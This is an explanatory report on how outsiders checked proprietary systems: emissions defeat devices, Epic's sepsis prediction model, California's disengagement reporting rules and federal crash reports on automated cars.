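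The same researchers examined the Fiat 500X, which a German environmental group had accused of exceeding emission limits. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test. The firmware contained a simpler mechanism, a timer that made purges of the NOx trap less frequent once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard emissions test. The program built to find Volkswagen's device could not detect a timer, so the researchers found this one by reading the code and documents themselves. They had reason to read closely because someone had already reported a problem with the car.

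### Whether the discovery was luck

Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, wrote on a slide that "serendipity played a major role". This is partly right. The team had set out to measure emissions in ordinary driving, with a much smaller budget than the roughly $194,000 it had proposed, and two of its three cars happened to contain the device. By then Volkswagen had been selling such cars for about five years. The EPA's routine checks had missed them, largely because those checks also took place on dynamometers.

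However, other groups were already measuring diesel cars on the road. By October 2014, ICCT (2014) had compiled data on 15 of them, and the European data came from outside organizations. Someone would probably have tested a Volkswagen in the United States before long, so luck is a poor explanation for the method's success.

The method also worked when regulators used it deliberately. In late September 2015 CARB told carmakers that it would start screening diesels for defeat devices. By November 2 it had alleged that Volkswagen's larger, 3.0-liter engines from model years 2014 to 2016 also had them. CARB (2015) reports that company officials then said the problem extended to all the 3.0-liter diesels back to 2009. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) turned the approach into a seven-step procedure that governments and outside groups can follow without access to the code.

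The follow-up depended more on circumstances. European researchers had reported high emissions on the road in 2011, three years before the West Virginia study, without exposing Volkswagen. The West Virginia measurements reached a California regulator that had its own laboratory and the authority to demand answers, and that kept asking for more than a year.

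## Epic's sepsis model: hospitals checking a proprietary predictor against patient outcomes

The engineers who tested Volkswagen's diesels had to collect their own data on the road, but hospitals that use software to predict sepsis can check its predictions against their existing records of which patients developed the condition. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan did this for Epic's widely used sepsis model and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported.

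Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* gives an estimate of 1.7 million adult hospitalizations for sepsis a year in the United States and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors miss many cases because the symptoms are vague.

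Epic Systems sells medical-records software that its chief executive says serves 54% of US patients (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

The model is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. Epic did not name the three systems and kept the model proprietary, so the public could see neither the weights nor the data behind them.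 The company said its customers had complete transparency. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it adequately.

### What the Michigan records showed

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A hospitalization counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code and, within a six-hour period, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure. By this definition, 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis.

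Their main measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. A model that scores patients at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every patient with sepsis above every patient without it has an AUC of 1.

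Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63. The company had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

Michigan's hospital sent alerts for scores of 6 or higher. The table scales the study's results to 1,000 admissions, with slight rounding so that the totals add up.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
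|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model missed 44 of the 66 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%. Of the 181 patients with alerts, 22 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. If the hospital had picked 181 patients at random, it would have found about 12 of the 66 cases.

Many of the 22 patients didn't need the alert, because their doctors gave them antibiotics in time anyway. In the full study, the model flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics by three hours after their sepsis began. That is about 5 per 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 patients with alerts.

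### Epic's objections

Epic replied that a higher threshold would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But it would also make the model miss more than the 67% of cases it missed at Michigan's threshold, which was within the 5 to 8 range Epic recommended. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

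The disagreement over definitions is more serious. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). His objection is persuasive because an early warning system has to be right before a patient becomes ill, and billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid, are a poor guide to the hour when that happens.

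The systematic review combined three outside studies, with 922,754 patients or encounters in total, and got an average AUC of 0.65, which suggests that Michigan was not simply an unusual hospital. Results varied greatly between hospitals, so another hospital could not use either Epic's figure or Michigan's to predict its own.

### Alerts that came after the doctors' suspicions

A prediction made before a patient meets the definition of sepsis can still be too late to help, because doctors may already have started treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested for this using 77,582 hospitalizations at the same medical center. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The study used the time of the first such order as a rough sign of when suspicion began. In 85% of sepsis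 cases, that order came before the patient met the definition.

They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
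| Only those before the definition and any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance when evaluated only on scores from before any orders. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same as the share among all patients. Including scores from after the patient was already ill can make the model look excellent, as the AUC of 0.87 in the top row shows.

One possible cause of this pattern is that medical records contain doctors' orders as well as patients' vital signs, so a model can raise its score because a doctor is already worried. Kamran and colleagues suspected that using antibiotics as an input was part of the problem.

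Another possible explanation is that the model had less information early in a hospital stay. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. When they excluded predictions made after the first order, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop for Epic's model supports the idea that it relied on doctors' suspicions. But the simple model's drop was more than half as large, so the difficulty of predicting sepsis early probably explains a good part of the result.

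A researcher with the model's weights could have tested the suspected cause directly by setting the antibiotics weight to zero, recalculating the scores and seeing how much they changed. Without that test, the researchers had fairly good evidence that the model depended on doctors' behavior but couldn't say how much each input contributed.

A separate evaluation found the same timing problem. At higher alert thresholds, doctors had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score was high enough to trigger an alert, according to EHRIntelligence.

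Epic answered the 2024 study by pointing to hospitals that had published evidence of better outcomes (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*). The best evidence on Epic's side is a randomized study of 598 emergency patients, described in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The 285 patients whose alerts were shown to staff got antibiotics sooner than the 313 whose alerts the hospital silenced.

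This doesn't contradict the Michigan results. An alert can prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion it already has, and emergency patients differ from people who become ill days into a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study elsewhere that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would need both kinds of evidence, since an AUC doesn't measure whether patients benefit, and nobody can tell from a trial in one emergency department how many cases the model misses elsewhere.

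### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic also switched to the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. The changes address several outside criticisms, although Epic may have had other reasons for making them.

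Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers excluded scores generated after doctors had begun to act. Epic had found 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with the developer's. The paper's source for Epic's figures is a video meeting with two Epic employees.

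The original model, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. At some hospitals, it worked much better than it had in the 2021 study.

The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different result. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has had no blood count. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

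Results also depend on whether the evaluator counts hospital visits or individual scores. The AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 come from counting each visit once. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted every score separately, the AUC for predicting sepsis at any later point in the stay was 0.72 to 0.83. At the same thresholds, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

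Even the improved definition may put the start of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

### Why hospitals could check the model

Michigan's researchers needed only black-box access to the model and the hospital's own records. They had a score and an outcome for every patient, including those who never triggered an alert, so they could count missed cases and calculate rates. Epic could not choose which cases they saw. Police and insurers hold some similar outcome records for road safety, but few customers of any product have records as complete as a hospital's.

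A hospital doesn't have to be huge to make this comparison either. For a hospital with 1,000 admissions and the same results as Michigan, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the AUC of roughly 0.56 to 0.70, entirely below the range Epic reported. Many hospitals probably lacked the staff to do the analysis. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally, and that more than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

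Outcome records also become less independent of a model once hospitals use it. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. The four health systems saw no significant change in their sepsis rates after switching to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But they had all used the original model's alerts before, so the comparison can't rule out an effect from having alerts at all.

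### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

Before choosing the original model, a hospital would have benefited from knowing how Epic defined sepsis and whether the inputs included treatments. US regulators later required developers to disclose such information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification program for medical-records software. Since January 2025, its HTI-1 rule has required developers that supply predictive tools with certified software to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these cover a tool's funding, intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance, among other things.

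A new rule, HTI-5, removes this disclosure requirement and the duty to apply risk management to the tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so disclosure is still required in early December.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC is probably right about clinicians, but most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. Many of these predictive tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

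Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power. They can also run a model on their own patients and compare its scores with the patients' outcomes before showing its alerts to anyone.

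## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Hospitals could count the cases Epic's model missed because they kept the patient records themselves. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, had no such records. From 2014 it relied on two figures that companies had to compile and report about their own test cars: the miles driven in autonomous mode, and the number of disengagements, or times that mode switched off because of a failure or a danger. Journalists divided the first figure by the second and ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. In April 2026 the DMV dropped the requirement, saying the reports had not provided meaningful insight into safety.

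### What companies had to report

The legal definition of a disengagement is in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. For a car with a test driver, it was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because of a detected failure in the technology, or because the driver had to take over immediately to operate the car safely. For a car without a driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

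Every company with a permit to test on public roads had to file a report by January 1, covering the 12 months to the end of November. For each reported disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The report also gave the autonomous miles each car had driven each month.

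These reports left out a great deal of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), the press release for the last full set, explains that companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The reports also excluded simulations, private roads, testing in other states, and any system below Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. Systems below Level 3 only assist a human driver.

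Deployed cars were exempt, so the reports excluded disengagements in a company's commercial service. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies needed a deployment permit to charge for rides, so the reports probably missed most of those passenger miles. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but the exemption was still in force in February 2026.

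### Apple's two counting rules

Apple's first report covered its tests of self-driving software on a fleet of Lexus SUVs from April 2017 to November 2018. According to AppleInsider, the letter that came with the report said Apple told its drivers to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as an approaching emergency vehicle, a construction zone or an unexpected object in the road. The software also handed back control when it detected a problem of its own.

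Until June 2018 Apple counted every takeover by a driver (40,198) and every disengagement by the software (36,359). From July it counted only "Important Disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

| Period | Autonomous miles | Disengagements counted | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 |
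| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

The second rate is more than 6,000 times better than the first. Apple's software may have improved as well, but we can't tell by how much, because the figures don't cover the same months under both rules. The letter mentioned an attached report on how Apple had identified disengagements before and after the change. That report might contain the answer, but it remains unpublished.

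Several news sites reported one disengagement every 1.1 miles, but that figure combines counts made under the two rules, so it isn't accurate for either period. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) favored the second rule, under which Apple would rank much better. But cautious takeovers by drivers account for only about half of the early count. Excluding those, the software still gave up control once every 0.68 miles.

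For 2018, Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement every 11,017 miles. That is about 34,000 times as far as Apple's cars went between disengagements under the first rule, and 5.5 times as far as under the second. Waymo may have used a third threshold, since each company decided for itself what to report, as MacRumors points out.

Apple's later figures are no easier to interpret. Fortune (2021) gives one disengagement every 118 miles for 2019 and one every 145 miles for 2020. The 2019 figure is about 100 times better than the 1.1-mile figure for 2018 but 17 times worse than the 2,005-mile figure. Neither change in the cars' performance is believable, and the most likely explanation seems to be that Apple again changed what it counted.

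Apple reported only 64 disengagements in 2019 and 130 in 2020, while its miles per disengagement rose from 118 to 145. Fortune took the rise as a sign that the technology had improved. With so few disengagements, a difference at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five if they were independent events and nothing about the car had changed.

### Easy roads and patient drivers

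California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old reports as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the old regulation mentioned only failures and safety. Apple's first rule fits the DMV's description. Apple's second rule was arguably too narrow even for the regulation, which covered a detected failure whether or not it could have caused harm.

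The companies drove on different roads, so even a stricter definition of disengagement would not have made their rates comparable. Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 500 miles downtown. A company that drives 90% of its test miles on freeways will report about 3,400 miles per disengagement. Another company with an identical car that drives only 10% of its test miles on freeways will report about 550. The regulation required companies to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so an outsider couldn't calculate a separate rate for each type of road. The companies could have supplied the mileage for each type from their logs.

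The number of miles per disengagement depends as much on how readily the driver takes over as on the route. Suppose the software makes 20 doubtful moves in 10,000 miles, two of which would end in a crash if the driver didn't intervene. If a cautious driver takes over all 20 times, the company reports 500 miles per disengagement. A driver who waits until a crash is otherwise certain takes over only twice, so the company reports 5,000. The second figure looks better even though the software is the same and the test is much more dangerous for everyone on the road.

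A company that wanted to look good could therefore tell its drivers to wait before taking over, or keep its cars away from difficult streets. Readers could not tell from the reports whether any company did so, because the reports recorded only the takeovers that happened. The companies also reported all the figures themselves, as 9to5Mac noted. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparisons between companies, but no other figures of this kind covered every company testing in the state.

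### What the reports were still good for

A trend within one company is more informative than a ranking of companies, if the company keeps its counting rule, routes and instructions to drivers roughly constant. Waymo described its 2018 disengagement rate as a 50% reduction. This is some evidence of progress, but readers had to trust that none of those things had changed, and they can be badly misled by assuming so, as Apple's figures show.

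The reported causes of disengagements were probably more useful than the rates. Apple sorted its software disengagements into four groups: perception (failing to detect, track or classify an object well enough), motion planning (failing to work out a path), controls, and communication between parts of the system. A roadside observer sees only that the car stopped driving itself, not which of these was the cause. Apple's list of situations in which drivers had to take over also shows where it did not yet trust its system.

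Some disengagements are themselves dangerous. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly paper, federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors could cause a diagnostic check to wrongly indicate that the car was not where it should be. Miles per disengagement counts this event the same as a driver taking over near a traffic cone.

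The companies had complained about the metric for years. In 2017 Apple told the DMV that disengagement reports did not give the public the clear data it needed on the safety of test vehicles. Commenters on the new rules argued that the reports were burdensome and included too many routine events with no bearing on safety, and the DMV largely accepted these arguments.

There was a reasonable case for keeping the reports as a record of why disengagements happened and of how much and where the cars drove, though it does little to defend miles per disengagement as a measure. The worst faults were fixable. The DMV could have written a stricter counting rule, asked for miles by type of road and ended the exemption for deployed cars. Even the routine takeovers that it regarded as noise had some value, because they showed which situations were too hard for the software.

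By 2025, disengagement counts no longer suited much of the testing. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, and 4.192 million of these were driverless, with nobody in the driver's seat to take over. A driverless car that gets into difficulty usually has to stop and wait for help, which it can do without leaving autonomous mode.

### The San Francisco blackout

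On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. During the blackout, so many requests came in at once that the staff could not keep up, according to Waymo's explanation in Smart Cities Dive. Cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

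Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the company's own data, reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

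Nobody could have learned of this problem from the disengagement reports. Waymo's commercial service was exempt, and even in a test fleet the wait would not have counted as a disengagement, because a car waiting for an answer is still in autonomous mode. San Francisco officials had seen milder versions of the problem. In January 2023 they told the state's utilities regulator about a series of 911 calls concerning self-driving cars that had stopped in traffic, some of them for hours. The DMV learned of such stops only from social media and news reports.

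Testing a single car at a dark signal would probably not have revealed the problem either. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The failure appeared when many cars needed help at the same time. Their stops were therefore not independent, so a rate per mile was a poor measure of the danger.

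An outsider could not have predicted that disabled cars would block traffic without knowing how often cars asked for confirmation and how many employees were there to answer. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

Waymo has since updated its software to give the cars more information about regional outages, but outsiders can't easily check this repair before the next large blackout. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) also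 reports his view that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. That seems right, since an earthquake could cut off power, roads and phone networks together.

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV had been working on new rules since 2024, and its plan to replace disengagement reports was already public when the power went out. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes the December 3, 2025 draft, which removed the reports. The final version, adopted on April 28, 2026, has separate requirements for test cars and deployed cars, in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

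| What the company reports | Test cars | Deployed cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver took over | Quarterly, if a person in the driver's seat took over |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for cars at Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No routine report |
| Miles traveled | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must also send the DMV their federal crash reports for both kinds of car.

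A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies have to report every failure that made a driver take over, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. They therefore can't use simulations to lower the number they report, but they still decide what counts as a malfunction. If a driver takes over because the software, working as designed, is about to make a bad decision, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. A robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat will have no driver takeovers to report.

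Hard braking has a numerical definition, which leaves less room for judgment. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), with a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration due to gravity) for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. These limits exclude gentle slowing and most braking on quiet city streets.

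For each event, the company has to name the type of object that the software detected as the reason to brake, and one of the options is "no recognized object". An observer in the next lane could measure the braking but not what the software detected, so this is a small piece of gray-box information. It could help explain why other drivers so often run into the back of automated cars. But the routine reports stop when a car moves from testing to deployment. A company applying for a deployment permit does have to submit its braking events from the previous 12 months.

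An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane after which a driverless car cannot continue and someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must include how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck nearby. San Francisco's supervisors could not get the number of minutes from Waymo at the hearing.

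Even so, the definition would probably have excluded most of the stops during the blackout. If a person moved the car only in the 63 retrievals, those were 4% of the 1,593 long stops. In the others, the cars presumably drove on by themselves once they had an answer. But the reporting form has an option for a car moved by a remote assistant's command, so the DMV could perhaps read the rule more broadly. It should settle this early, or companies will again count in different ways.

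### What the safety case adds

A company applying for a permit must now also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover subjects including testing, cybersecurity, remote operations, incident handling and risks specific to AI. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review it. The federal equivalent is voluntary, and companies have tended to submit only general descriptions of their products, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

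The DMV receives a description of the evidence but decided not to require all the supporting material, which could be highly technical and very long. Companies have to outline only the non-proprietary parts of the system's design. The DMV can ask for more, but it has to know what to ask for. Volkswagen's applications left out the software that mattered, which shows the weakness of relying on a developer's description. The section on remote operations must include response times, but the number of employees per car isn't on the list of required contents.

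Much depends on the safety case because the required test mileage proves little about safety. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out a minimum of 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for an ordinary car. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about one reported crash per 530,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash.

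### Early problems

The first quarterly reports for deployed cars cover July to September 2026. An outsider with immobilizations and miles for the same fleet could finally calculate a failure rate for a commercial robotaxi service. But the public may get less than the DMV does, because companies also supply a redacted version of their reports, which is the one the DMV may release under the state's public records law.

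Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law. The notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly paper. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, so the DMV depends on the company to forward a complaint about its own car. The officer must also confirm that the car was driving itself. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had objected when a revised draft of the rules dropped a requirement for an indicator visible from outside the car.

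The new rules gave the DMV a wider choice of penalties. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but now it can restrict where and when cars operate, and how many. It used this power on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo says there was no collision and nobody was hurt.

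The company had already reported this kind of failure in July, when it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The report states that the company's cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It gives two possible causes: the software might not recognize the zone, or might put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. In November the DMV said the cars had continued to enter construction zones despite corrective action.

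If a car drives smoothly into a closed lane without braking hard, getting stuck or hitting anything, none of the new routine reports would include it. A test driver would have taken over, and the old rules would have required the company to report that as a disengagement. In 2018, Apple listed construction zones among the places where its drivers had to take control. When a car has no driver, the DMV has to rely on police, road crews and passers-by to learn of such incidents. The DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280 in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Another driver had caught it on video (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

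## Federal crash reports on automated vehicles and what Cruise left out

California's new crash reports follow a federal format. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of automated cars. A crash usually leaves evidence that other people can see, such as a damaged car or an injured person, so a company has less room to decide what counts than it had with disengagements. Researchers have used the reports to build a fairly strong case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. But the company involved writes the account of each crash, and in October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, left out that its car had dragged a woman along the road.

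### Who reports, and how fast

NHTSA sent the original order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), such as Tesla's robotaxis. It also covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. Full Self-Driving (FSD) in Tesla customers' cars is a Level 2 system.

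A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this window, the company would not have to report a crash if the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. The deadlines below come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
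| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it has not confirmed the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

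These rules took effect on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update within ten days. They also had to report any crash of an automated driving system that damaged property, however slightly. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin. It adds that most companies contacted it directly about serious crashes anyway.

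The amendment also ended reports of Level 2 crashes in which the only listed consequence was a tow. Consumer Reports criticized this change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, arguing that the agency should have strengthened the program instead. The new damage threshold can also exclude minor injuries. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi, does $500 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck, the company no longer has to report the crash unless the passenger goes to the hospital. Counts of minor injuries from before and after June 2025 are therefore not quite comparable.

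In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The current version lasts until April 2028. If the federal government ends the requirement, companies in California will still have to send the same reports to the DMV, according to the California State Assembly paper.

### What the public file lacks

NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet that anyone can download. The biggest gap is that companies don't have to report how many cars they operate or how far the cars drive. The Assembly paper gives 1,352 crashes of automated cars in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These counts alone don't show whether California's streets are harder for the cars or the companies drive more there.

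Several commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that NHTSA can request mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for the agency, which may need only one alarming crash to start asking questions, but it doesn't help passengers or insurers, who can't open a federal investigation.

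Mileage would not be enough to compare manufacturers' Level 2 systems. Some manufacturers receive data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others learn of it only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good data links may therefore report more crashes than one with poor links. The extra reports can make its cars look more dangerous.

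The public version also gives only the month of each crash and omits the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. That protects people's privacy, but it makes an entry harder to match with a police report. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three more fields confidential:

- the name of the software version
- whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for
- the narrative, a free-text description of what happened before, during and after the crash

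The narrative is the most important of the three. The other fields may show that a car going straight hit a cyclist, but usually only the narrative can explain why. Companies are supposed to mark only the words that need protection. The marked text stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the request.

### Tesla's redacted narratives

For most of a year, Tesla marked the whole narrative of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information. It was the only operator of an automated driving system to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla then released all 17 narratives. Electrek judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though it found a few of the others concerning.

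Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote employee seems to have been driving the car in at least two of the crashes. Anyone counting crashes from fields other than the narrative would probably have blamed the software for both. The redactions had therefore hidden facts that helped Tesla's case as well as facts that hurt it. However, Tesla wrote the narratives, and outsiders still can't check them against video.

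The robotaxi narratives appear to have stayed public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, about a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour near a work zone. One of the two riders later claimed to have sought medical care.

Tesla still redacts its reports on customers' cars. In June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to ask why it allowed this, since the agency can reject a claim of confidentiality (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The federal records were still redacted in November, when *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on.

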